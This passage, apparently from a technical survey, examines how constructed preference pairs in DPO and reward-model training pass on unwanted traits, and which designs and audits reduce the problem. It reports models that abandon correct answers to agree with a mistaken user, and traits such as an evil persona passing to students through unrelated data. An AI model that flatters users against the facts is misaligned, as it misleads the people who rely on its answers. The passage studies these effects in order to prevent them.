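A few bad examples don't seem to have caused the damage. Only 4 percent of the OLMo 3 pairs are conversations with more than one turn, and a search of these found just 11 in which the user corrected a fact. In all 11, both responses did what the user asked, and the chosen one was better.

The researchers also measured agreement more broadly by having a model judge, Sonnet 5, score how strongly each response endorsed a view expressed by the user. About 6 percent of both the chosen and the rejected responses showed agreement. When only one response in a pair endorsed a false view, it was the chosen one in 10.6 percent of those pairs. When only one endorsed a true view, it was the chosen one in 87.3 percent. The labels therefore favoured correcting the user when the user was wrong, but the trained model still became more likely to give in.

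Next, they tried to find the responsible pairs with probe-based data attribution, a method that Xiao and Aranguri introduced in 2026. It works in four steps:

1. Record the internal activations of the model before and after DPO as it answers the test questions, and take the average difference. This gives a direction that represents the change in behaviour.
2. For each training pair, run both responses through the SFT model and subtract the rejected response's activations from the chosen one's.
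3. Rank the pairs by how closely their difference matches the direction from the first step.
4. Remove the highest-ranked pairs and train again.

Xiao and Aranguri had used this to remove 63 percent of another unwanted behaviour by dropping 30,000 pairs. Blank and colleagues dropped up to 60,000 pairs but couldn't reduce sycophantic agreement.

Their experiments with smaller datasets help to explain why. They trained the SFT model on random samples of the size-labelled pairs:

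| Size-labelled pairs used | Gave up a correct answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% |
| 10,000 | 14.3% |
| 20,000 | 17.9% |
| 50,000 | 27.3% |
| 75,000 | 31.1% |
| 100,000 | 33.0% |

Even if all 60,000 removed pairs had come from the size-labelled half, about 65,000 size-labelled pairs would have remained. According to the table, that many random pairs are enough to raise the rate to around 30 percent. Filtering could have worked only if the removed pairs were much more influential than the rest. The failure of one filtering method doesn't prove that every pair contributes equally, but that failure and the steady rise in the table both suggest that the signal is spread across many pairs.

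All the trained models come from the OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 projects and have 7 or 8 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently. The study also covers only one behaviour in one kind of conversation. The user in the test is always wrong, so a model that never changes its answer gets a perfect score. Qwen3 0.6B almost never gave in to most objections, but this may reflect a habit of repeating its previous answer more than confidence in that answer. When the objection named a wrong option, it gave in 59.1 percent of the time, slightly more than Qwen3 32B at 54.0 percent.

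### How unrelated examples can add up

Earlier experiments had passed on traits through data that seemed unrelated to them. In their lecture notes, *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Syla and Li (2026) describe one such experiment by Cloud and colleagues. A model told "you really love owls" wrote lists of numbers, and a second model trained to imitate those lists became much more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning.

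A possible explanation comes from Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, the research on which the lecture was based. They start from the effect of a system prompt, an instruction that a model receives before the conversation. Given a system prompt $s$, they score every pair in an existing preference dataset by

$$w = \log\frac{p(y_c \mid x, s)}{p(y_r \mid x, s)} - \log\frac{p(y_c \mid x)}{p(y_r \mid x)}$$

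where $p$ is the probability that the scoring model gives to a response. The score is positive if the instruction makes the model favour the chosen response more than it otherwise would. Suppose the instruction is to answer in Spanish, and both responses to the question about the egg are in English. The instruction makes both less likely, but perhaps one slightly less so than the other. Aden-Ali and colleagues keep only the highest-scoring pairs and train a student on them without the instruction. They call this method logit-linear selection.

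Students trained on pairs selected in this way behaved as if they had received the instruction. They came to prefer a particular animal, answered in a language that didn't appear in the data, or adopted a malicious persona. The researchers had filtered out examples directly related to the behaviour. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) repeated the procedure with DPO and found that selected pairs strengthened the intended trait more than random ones did.

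The theory rests on an approximation. For a given model, the log probability of a response under an instruction is roughly the inner product of two vectors, one for the instruction and one for the prompt and response together:

$$\log p(y \mid x, s) \approx \langle \phi(s), \psi(x, y) \rangle$$

Syla and Li report that about 10,000 dimensions capture much of the pattern in real models. If $\phi(\varnothing)$ is the vector for no instruction, substituting this into the score gives

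$$w \approx \big\langle \phi(s) - \phi(\varnothing),\; \psi(x, y_c) - \psi(x, y_r) \big\rangle$$

The first vector is the direction the instruction moves the model, and the second is the direction training on the pair moves it. Most pairs have nothing to do with owls or Spanish, but few of their vectors are exactly perpendicular to the instruction's vector. Selection keeps the pairs whose vectors point slightly towards the instruction's.

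A rough calculation shows how leanings too small to notice in a single pair can add up. Suppose each pair moves the model by one unit, of which only 0.01 is in the direction of the trait, and the rest is random. After 100 pairs, the model has moved 1 unit towards the trait and about 10 units in random directions. After 100,000 pairs, it has moved 1,000 units towards the trait but only about 316 in random directions, because random movements largely cancel out.

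Two fixed generators could produce a consistent leaning without any selection. If the chosen generator is more deferential than the rejected one, nearly every pair may lean slightly towards deference. This would explain why Blank and colleagues found no small group of harmful pairs. They also applied logit-linear selection to the size-labelled pairs, using an instruction to yield to social pressure. Training on the 25,000 highest-scoring pairs made the student at most three points more sycophantic than training on 25,000 random pairs, although the same method worked on Tülu 2.5, an older dataset with more varied sources. These results fit the idea that the signal was already present throughout the size-labelled pairs, but they aren't direct evidence of it. The traits might also pass through a meaningful feature of the text, such as a more accommodating tone, that the search for agreement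 didn't measure.

Using a generator from a different model family than the student does not guarantee that traits won't pass between them. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), Cloud and colleagues observed the effect when the generator and student shared a base model, which OLMo 3 and Qwen3 do not. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that traits can pass between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and architectures, although the strength varies a lot. The pairs that Aden-Ali and colleagues selected also worked on models other than the one that had scored them.

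### When the signal is in the label alone

In constructed pairs, a trait could pass through the responses, the labels or both. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) tests the labels alone, though its labels came from a judge model rather than from construction. Qwen 2.5 7B, with no special instructions, wrote five lists of numbers for each prompt. The judge was a second copy of the model with a system prompt telling it, for example, to love cats. For each list, the researchers calculated how much more likely the judge was to write it with that prompt than with a neutral one. The list with the largest increase became the chosen response, and the list with the smallest became the rejected response.

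The same unbiased model wrote both responses, so the preference for cats could reach the student only through the choice between them. After DPO, the student's preference for cats was 5.5 points higher than a control model's. With the labels swapped, it was 7.9 points lower. SFT on the chosen lists raised it by only 0.9 points. The effect was weak for pandas, and the researchers struggled to get consistent results across animals.

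Kim and Choi (2026) found in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* that a judge can also pass on a trait through scores in reinforcement learning. The effects were small. A typical one changed the relative likelihood of two animal names by about 7 percent, and the researchers detected none when the judge came from a different model family. But both studies' results mean that replacing constructed labels with judged ones doesn't automatically prevent this transfer.

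### Do desirable traits transfer too?

The mechanism doesn't distinguish good traits from bad ones, and experiments outside preference training suggest that both can pass between models. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on school mathematics and then had it write only numbers. Student models trained to imitate those numbers became better at mathematics, and improved further with more data. Control students improved much less. When a model instructed to be evil wrote the numbers, 10.7 percent of its students' answers were unsafe after 10,000 examples and 33.7 percent after 40,000, compared with 2.0 percent in the control.

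Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) report in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* that students that had learned to give harmful answers behaved well again after learning from a well-behaved teacher. Neither of these studies used preference pairs, so although they show that helpful traits can pass from teacher to student, they don't show that constructed labels would pass them on.

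The evidence from constructed pairs is mixed. The reversed labels in Blank and colleagues' study passed on a desirable trait, since the student almost stopped giving up correct answers, but its accuracy on MMLU fell from 56.3 to 39.3 percent. The student had also picked up long-windedness from Qwen3 0.6B, and part of the drop came from long answers that hit the length limit before naming an option. Ranking Llama 3.2 1B above Llama 3.1 8B did less damage. It cut the rate of giving in from 12.5 to 5.1 percent, while accuracy on the questions with a readable answer stayed at about 57 percent. Still, few developers would want to train a model to prefer a much weaker model's responses.

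Geng and colleagues' jailbreak tests are less encouraging. For two of their model pairs, the chosen responses came from the model that was more resistant to jailbreaks, but the student didn't become more resistant. However, its starting score was already high, which left little room for improvement. A cleaner test would take two versions of one model that differ only in a desirable trait, have both answer unrelated prompts, and use the paired answers to train a student that clearly lacks the trait.

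## Which checks and designs make constructed pairs better?

The most promising design change is to make the two responses alike in everything except quality. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo revise a smaller model's answers and ranked the revisions above the originals. Training on these pairs improved the smaller model by up to 7.65 points on a benchmark. When they instead ranked answers GPT-4 Turbo wrote from scratch above the smaller model's, DPO made the model worse. Other remedies add ties, give suspect pairs less weight or bring back a judge. None of these reliably removes the hidden traits that two generators can pass on, so a developer also has to test the generators.

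### Revising the rejected response

The method is called CLAIR (contrastive learning from AI revisions). The model being trained, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, answers a prompt, and its answer becomes the rejected response. GPT-4 Turbo then revises the answer to make it clearer, more correct and more engaging, leaving unchanged every part that needs no correction. The revision becomes the chosen response.

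In the published example, the user supplies a table of five restaurants. The model writes in one line that two are in Paris and in the next line that three are. The revision corrects the first line and keeps the outline. It also adds a remark about Paris as a culinary capital, which the table doesn't support, so even a minimal revision can introduce irrelevant differences.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues compared CLAIR with three other ways of making pairs from the same 32,000 prompts. They trained the model for 18 passes over each dataset with several losses and tested it after each pass on MixEval-Hard, a set of questions with known answers. The table gives the change in score in points.

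| Chosen over rejected | DPO, best of 18 | DPO, average of 18 | Best loss for these pairs, best of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo's revision over Llama's answer (CLAIR) | +0.55 | −1.68 | +7.65 |
| Better over worse of two Llama answers, judged | +4.00 | +0.56 | +4.65 |
| Better over worse of other models' answers, judged | +1.10 | −0.74 | +2.70 |
| GPT-4 Turbo's fresh answer over Llama's answer | −5.00 | −6.94 | +2.45 |

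The first and last rows are the most relevant. Both have constructed labels and chosen responses from GPT-4 Turbo, but the revisions did better with DPO and with the best loss. The 2.45 in the last row came from SFT, which ignores the rejected responses. The two datasets produced very similar training curves, so a developer watching only the curves wouldn't have noticed that one dataset gave worse results.

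The case for CLAIR over judged pairs is weaker. With DPO, CLAIR did worse than judged pairs of Llama's own answers. Its 7.65 points came from a loss called APO-zero:

$$-\sigma(r_c) + \sigma(r_r)$$

Here $r_c$ and $r_r$ are DPO's implicit scores for the chosen and rejected responses. DPO only widens the difference between them, which it can do while making both responses less likely. APO-zero separately pushes the chosen response's likelihood up and the rejected one's down.

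The researchers also used the test itself to pick the best of 18 versions, which inflates every figure in the "best" columns. CLAIR's average gain with APO-zero was 2.93 points. On a later version of the benchmark, its lead over judged pairs shrank from 3.0 points to 0.6. More than half of the 7.65-point gain came from one set of trivia questions, while the score on MMLU questions fell from 43.7 to 39.0.

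CLAIR needs one call to a stronger model per prompt, so it doesn't suit a developer without one. GPT-4 Turbo has also edited every chosen response and no rejected one, so the trained model can still learn the reviser's habits. Although D'Oosterlinck and colleagues discarded revisions that changed the length too much, the trained model's answers grew by about 520 characters with APO-zero and 970 with DPO.

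### Adding pairs in which the cue is useless

A developer can also keep the original pairs and add new ones that don't reward the shortcut. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (*RRM*, 2024) made new pairs by borrowing responses from other prompts. For each original pair, they took the chosen and rejected responses to two other prompts. They ranked both original responses above each of the four borrowed ones, which made eight pairs, and marked the six possible pairs of borrowed responses as ties. If the original prompt is about boiling an egg, for example, a plain answer to it ranks above a well-formatted list about tax returns.

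In the eight ranked pairs, responses that people or models originally chose win as often as they lose. Lists are therefore equally common among winning and losing responses, however often each generator produces them. In the earlier shortcut example, the presence of a list predicted 85 percent of the labels. Mixing each original pair with its eight new ones would lower that to 54 percent.

However, the cue remains just as strong in the original pairs. A reward model that can detect that both responses fit the prompt can still use the list to choose between them.

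Even so, the method worked well on a mixture of 700,000 pairs. The chosen response was longer in about 60 percent of them. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6 to 84.2 percent, although accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6 to 90.6. Liu, Xiong and colleagues also trained language models with DPO on pairs labelled by each reward model. Using the new reward model's labels raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 33.5 to 52.5 percent and shortened the average answer from 2,416 to 1,723 characters. Without the ties, the win rate was still 51.7 percent, so nearly all of the benefit came from ranking relevant answers above borrowed ones.

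Borrowing requires no new text, but it creates 14 extra pairs for each original. After filtering, the training set was still more than three times its original size.

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, extended this idea with rewritten responses. In their method, called Crome, Gemini 2.0 Flash identifies five qualities that matter, such as factual accuracy and relevance. It then rewrites rejected responses to improve one quality and chosen responses to worsen one. Each improved version is ranked above its original and each worsened version below.

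Unlike CLAIR, this method uses Gemini's rewrites as both chosen and rejected responses, so recognising Gemini's style doesn't reveal the label, at least if the two kinds of rewrite are equally common.

Crome then places pairs of responses under an unrelated prompt and marks them as ties. If $m$ is the difference between the two scores, the loss on a tie is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log \sigma(m) + \log \sigma(-m)\big]$$

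which is lowest when the scores are equal. The table gives the accuracy of reward models built on Gemma 2 9B, in percent. reWordBench repeats RewardBench's questions after changes that shouldn't affect the ranking, such as paraphrases or added quotation marks.

| Training data | RewardBench | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 79.1 | 61.5 |
| With borrowed responses (Liu, Xiong and colleagues) | 83.5 | 65.7 |
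| With Crome's rewrites and ties | 85.5 | 69.8 |

Every version of Crome with ties beat the version without them. Ties may matter more here than in the earlier method because rewriting one quality often changes style too, and ties discourage the reward model from using those changes. The practical benefit was smaller than the table suggests. When reward models that compare two responses at a time picked the best of 32 answers to harmful prompts, attacks succeeded 42.1 percent of the time with ordinary training and 39.4 percent with Crome.

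Crome takes a lot of compute. It generates about ten times the original amount of data before filtering, and the final dataset is about 3.5 times the original size. Its rewrites can also change qualities other than the intended one. Srivastava and colleagues started from UltraFeedback, whose labels came from a judge, so their results don't show how well Crome would work on pairs from two fixed generators.

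### Which ties to use

A model learns nothing from a tie if it already gives both responses the same score. In the simplified analysis in *Selective Tie Learning*, the average update from a tie is proportional to $\tanh(m/2)$, where $m$ is the difference in score, so larger differences produce larger updates. A developer can therefore train on the ordinary pairs first, score the candidate ties, and keep those with the largest differences.

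In one test, a small Llama model learned to recommend hotels from data in which irrelevant details, such as the building's age, predicted the better hotel. The test data reversed that relation. Adding 500 ties selected by score difference gave 92.1 percent accuracy, compared with 74.6 percent for 500 random ties. In a similar test with emojis, the figures were 68.4 and 59.3 percent. The researchers had created both cues and knew exactly how to change them, but nobody has a comparable list of the habits of two language models.

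Researchers usually label each tie at random. *Style-Debiased DPO* instead labels all its ties to favour the same style, so that they cancel the style bias of the other pairs. For example, if the chosen responses in the other pairs use more lists, the ties would favour responses without lists. This can remove a bias that random labels leave in place, but it requires the style difference to be about the same throughout the data. If the difference varies between multiple-choice questions and free text, one correction may be too strong for the first and too weak for the second.

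### Giving suspect pairs less weight

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, look for pairs on which a reward model is currently using a shortcut. Before training, simple rules create altered versions of the chosen response with less formatting, wordiness or stock phrasing. During training, the method measures how far these changes move the score difference between the two responses, and how often they make the rejected response win. It combines the two into a sensitivity $s$ and multiplies the pair's loss by

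$$w = \max(0.1,\; 1 - s)$$

A pair with a sensitivity of 0.6 thus gets a weight of 0.4, and no pair's weight falls below 0.1.

On RM-Bench, this raised the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter reward model from 69.0 to 73.1 percent and that of an 8-billion-parameter one from 72.2 to 74.2 percent. On the hard cases, in which the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 41.3 to 50.0 percent, which is still no better than guessing.

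Computing the weights only once, before training, gave 66.4 percent, worse than using no weights. Liu, Miao and colleagues explain that an untrained reward model hasn't learned the shortcuts, so its sensitivity doesn't show which pairs will encourage them. Updating the weights during training adds computation because the altered responses have to be scored repeatedly.

They used HelpSteer3, a preference dataset in which some pairs depend on style more than others. But when pairs come from two fixed generators, nearly all of them may contain the same cue. Giving them all a weight of 0.4 would then mostly act like a lower learning rate, because the cue would be just as common after weighting. The method also alters only chosen responses, so it can miss a cue in the rejected ones, such as a disclaimer.

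### Gaps that are too wide or too narrow

A larger quality gap makes wrong labels less likely, but the worst available response isn't necessarily the best one to reject. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) sampled 200 responses to each prompt from the model being trained and scored them with a reward model. They picked seven of these responses: the highest and lowest scoring, the one closest to the mean score $\mu$, and the four closest to one and two standard deviations $\sigma$ on either side of it. They made a dataset from each of the 21 possible pairings and trained four models on these datasets.

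The best pairs usually ranked a response scoring near $\mu + 2\sigma$ above one scoring near $\mu - 2\sigma$. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, these pairs gave a length-adjusted win rate of 48.2 percent on AlpacaEval 2, about three points more than ranking the highest-scoring response above the lowest. Ranking $\mu + 2\sigma$ above $\mu + \sigma$ gave only 34.6 percent, presumably because the responses were too similar.

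The pairs with the widest gap had the lowest training loss, which Xiao and colleagues see as a possible sign of overfitting. The lowest-scoring of 200 responses may also be an outlier, such as an endless repetition, that the model would rarely write again. Learning to avoid it would then do little to improve ordinary answers.

Their practical rule is to reject the lowest-scoring of five random responses and choose the highest-scoring of all the samples. They describe the lowest of five as a stand-in for $\mu - 2\sigma$, but in a normal distribution it averages only about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean. The rule seems to work by avoiding extremes rather than by hitting that exact point.

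The rule also takes a lot of sampling for a small gain. It reached 49.1 percent with 400 samples per prompt, while an earlier project had reported 48.2 percent with the usual highest-over-lowest pairs from five samples. In Xiao and colleagues' own runs, the usual method reached only 42.0 percent with 400 samples, so the rule mainly keeps extra samples from making results worse.

Because these labels came from a reward model and the same model wrote both responses, the results don't show that a much weaker generator is a bad source of rejected responses. OLMo 3 improved when Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected responses. For constructed pairs, it makes more sense to try two or three weaker generators on a small sample than to assume that the weakest is best.

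### What a judge filter removes

A judge can keep a constructed label, drop the pair or replace the label. ALMoST dropped pairs, while the relabelling experiment with RLCD's pairs replaced the labels. Yeh and Li compared ways of cleaning four datasets and found that dropping pairs is usually safer.

Their further tests support dropping a pair when most of six reward models disagree with its ranking. Across five models and four datasets, this raised the average score in 15 of 20 cases. It also helped on all four datasets when they trained with robust DPO, a loss designed for wrong labels, so using such a loss doesn't make filtering redundant.

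One result suggests that small differences in these scores may be unreliable. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the committee's majority vote raised the average by about two points. Dropping only the pairs that all six members voted against should have had a milder effect, but it lowered the average from 6.3 to 3.3.

A judge filter helps least on close pairs. The table uses the earlier example, in which the judge and the label are always right on the easiest 60 percent of pairs and random on the rest.

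| Treatment | Pairs kept | Labels that are right | Close pairs among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every constructed label | 100% | 80% | 40% |
| Replace every label with the judge's | 100% | 80% | 40% |
| Drop pairs on which they disagree | 80% | 87.5% | 25% |

Dropping pairs makes the dataset more accurate only because it removes half of the close pairs. Half of the labels on the remaining close pairs are still wrong. The model then trains mostly on obvious contrasts and learns less about subtle errors, such as one wrong date in an otherwise good answer. If the judge also scores lists higher, the filter will tend to keep pairs whose chosen response has a list, which strengthens the shortcut.

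Liu, Xiong and colleagues, and also Srivastava and colleagues, filtered in the opposite direction, keeping the added pairs that an existing reward model got wrong or was unsure about. This preserves difficult examples but raises the share of wrong labels. The risk is fairly low when the preferred response answers the prompt and the rejected one answers a different prompt, and much higher when the label is based on model size. A reasonable compromise is to drop the pairs that the judge rejects, but have people read a few hundred of them and put back the good ones.

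### An audit of 500 pairs

A developer can audit a constructed dataset before training on all of it. The first step is to draw 500 random pairs and note the subject of each prompt. The figures in the example below are invented.

**Blind comparison.** Two people read each pair in random order, without seeing which generator wrote which response. They may declare a tie, and a third person settles disagreements. At three minutes per reading, 500 pairs take about 50 hours, not counting third readings. If 14 percent of the pairs are reversed, the margin of error on that figure is about three percentage points.

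If the readers find 70 reversed pairs, and 30 of them are among the 50 prompts about safety, the label is wrong on 60 percent of the safety prompts and about 9 percent of the others. The developer should leave the safety prompts out or label them another way. This check is less reliable for rare subjects because the readers see too few pairs about them. Even if none of the 50 safety pairs were reversed, the true reversal rate could be as high as 6 percent.

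**Length alone.** The next check counts how often the chosen response is the longer one, and splits the count by the readers' verdict.

| Readers' verdict | Pairs | Chosen response is longer |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen response is better | 320 | 256 (80%) |
| Tie | 110 | 88 (80%) |
| Rejected response is better | 70 | 56 (80%) |

The ties are the most informative row. If the chosen responses were longer only because better answers need more words, length would predict about half of the labels on ties. Here it predicts 80 percent, well outside the 41 to 59 percent or so that chance would usually produce. Length therefore depends on the generator, and a limit on the length difference like OLMo 3's is worth trying. The check takes minutes, but it should also be run on each subject separately, since opposite biases can cancel out in the combined result.

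The developer trains a simple classifier to predict the label from style alone, using about ten features such as lists, headings, bold text, boxed answers, opening words and disclaimers. The developer trains it on 400 pairs, tests it on the other 100, and does this five times so that every pair is tested once. Curci and colleagues used a similar classifier to expose formatting cues.

Here too, accuracy on ties matters most, because high accuracy on the other pairs could reflect real differences in quality. If style predicts the label on ties, the developer can revise the responses, add ties or use more generators. Low accuracy is only partly reassuring, since the classifier can't detect a habit that nobody listed as a feature.

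**Reversed labels.** The developer trains three copies of the same model on the 500 pairs, one with the constructed labels, one with reversed labels and one with random labels. The constructed labels should give the best result and the reversed labels the worst. If all three copies improve equally, the gain probably doesn't come from the labels. Lyu and Rahmani saw an effect with only 465 pairs.

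Reversing the labels also reverses any shortcut, so the developer should compare the length and formatting of the three models' answers as well as their benchmark scores. Differences may be too small to distinguish from chance, but the runs take little compute, so they are worth repeating with several random seeds, and on more pairs if the result is unclear.

**The generators' traits.** Finally, both generators and the model in training take the same tests for unwanted behaviour, such as giving in to a user who is wrong, complying with jailbreaks or refusing harmless requests. On a 300-question test, for example, one generator might give up 42 correct answers when a user wrongly disagrees, while the other gives up three. If the first generator wrote the chosen responses, that gap is a warning, even though a rate of 14 percent may seem tolerable. Blank and colleagues found that a similar gap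 made the trained model give in much more often than either generator.

Searching the pairs for bad ones is a poor substitute for these tests, even with specially trained probes. According to *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, removing 30,000 pairs flagged by a probe reduced OLMo 3's sycophancy only slightly. Replacing one of the generators is therefore a better response to a failed test than searching for bad pairs. Testing the generators takes only a few thousand model answers, but it can't reveal a trait that nobody thought to test for.
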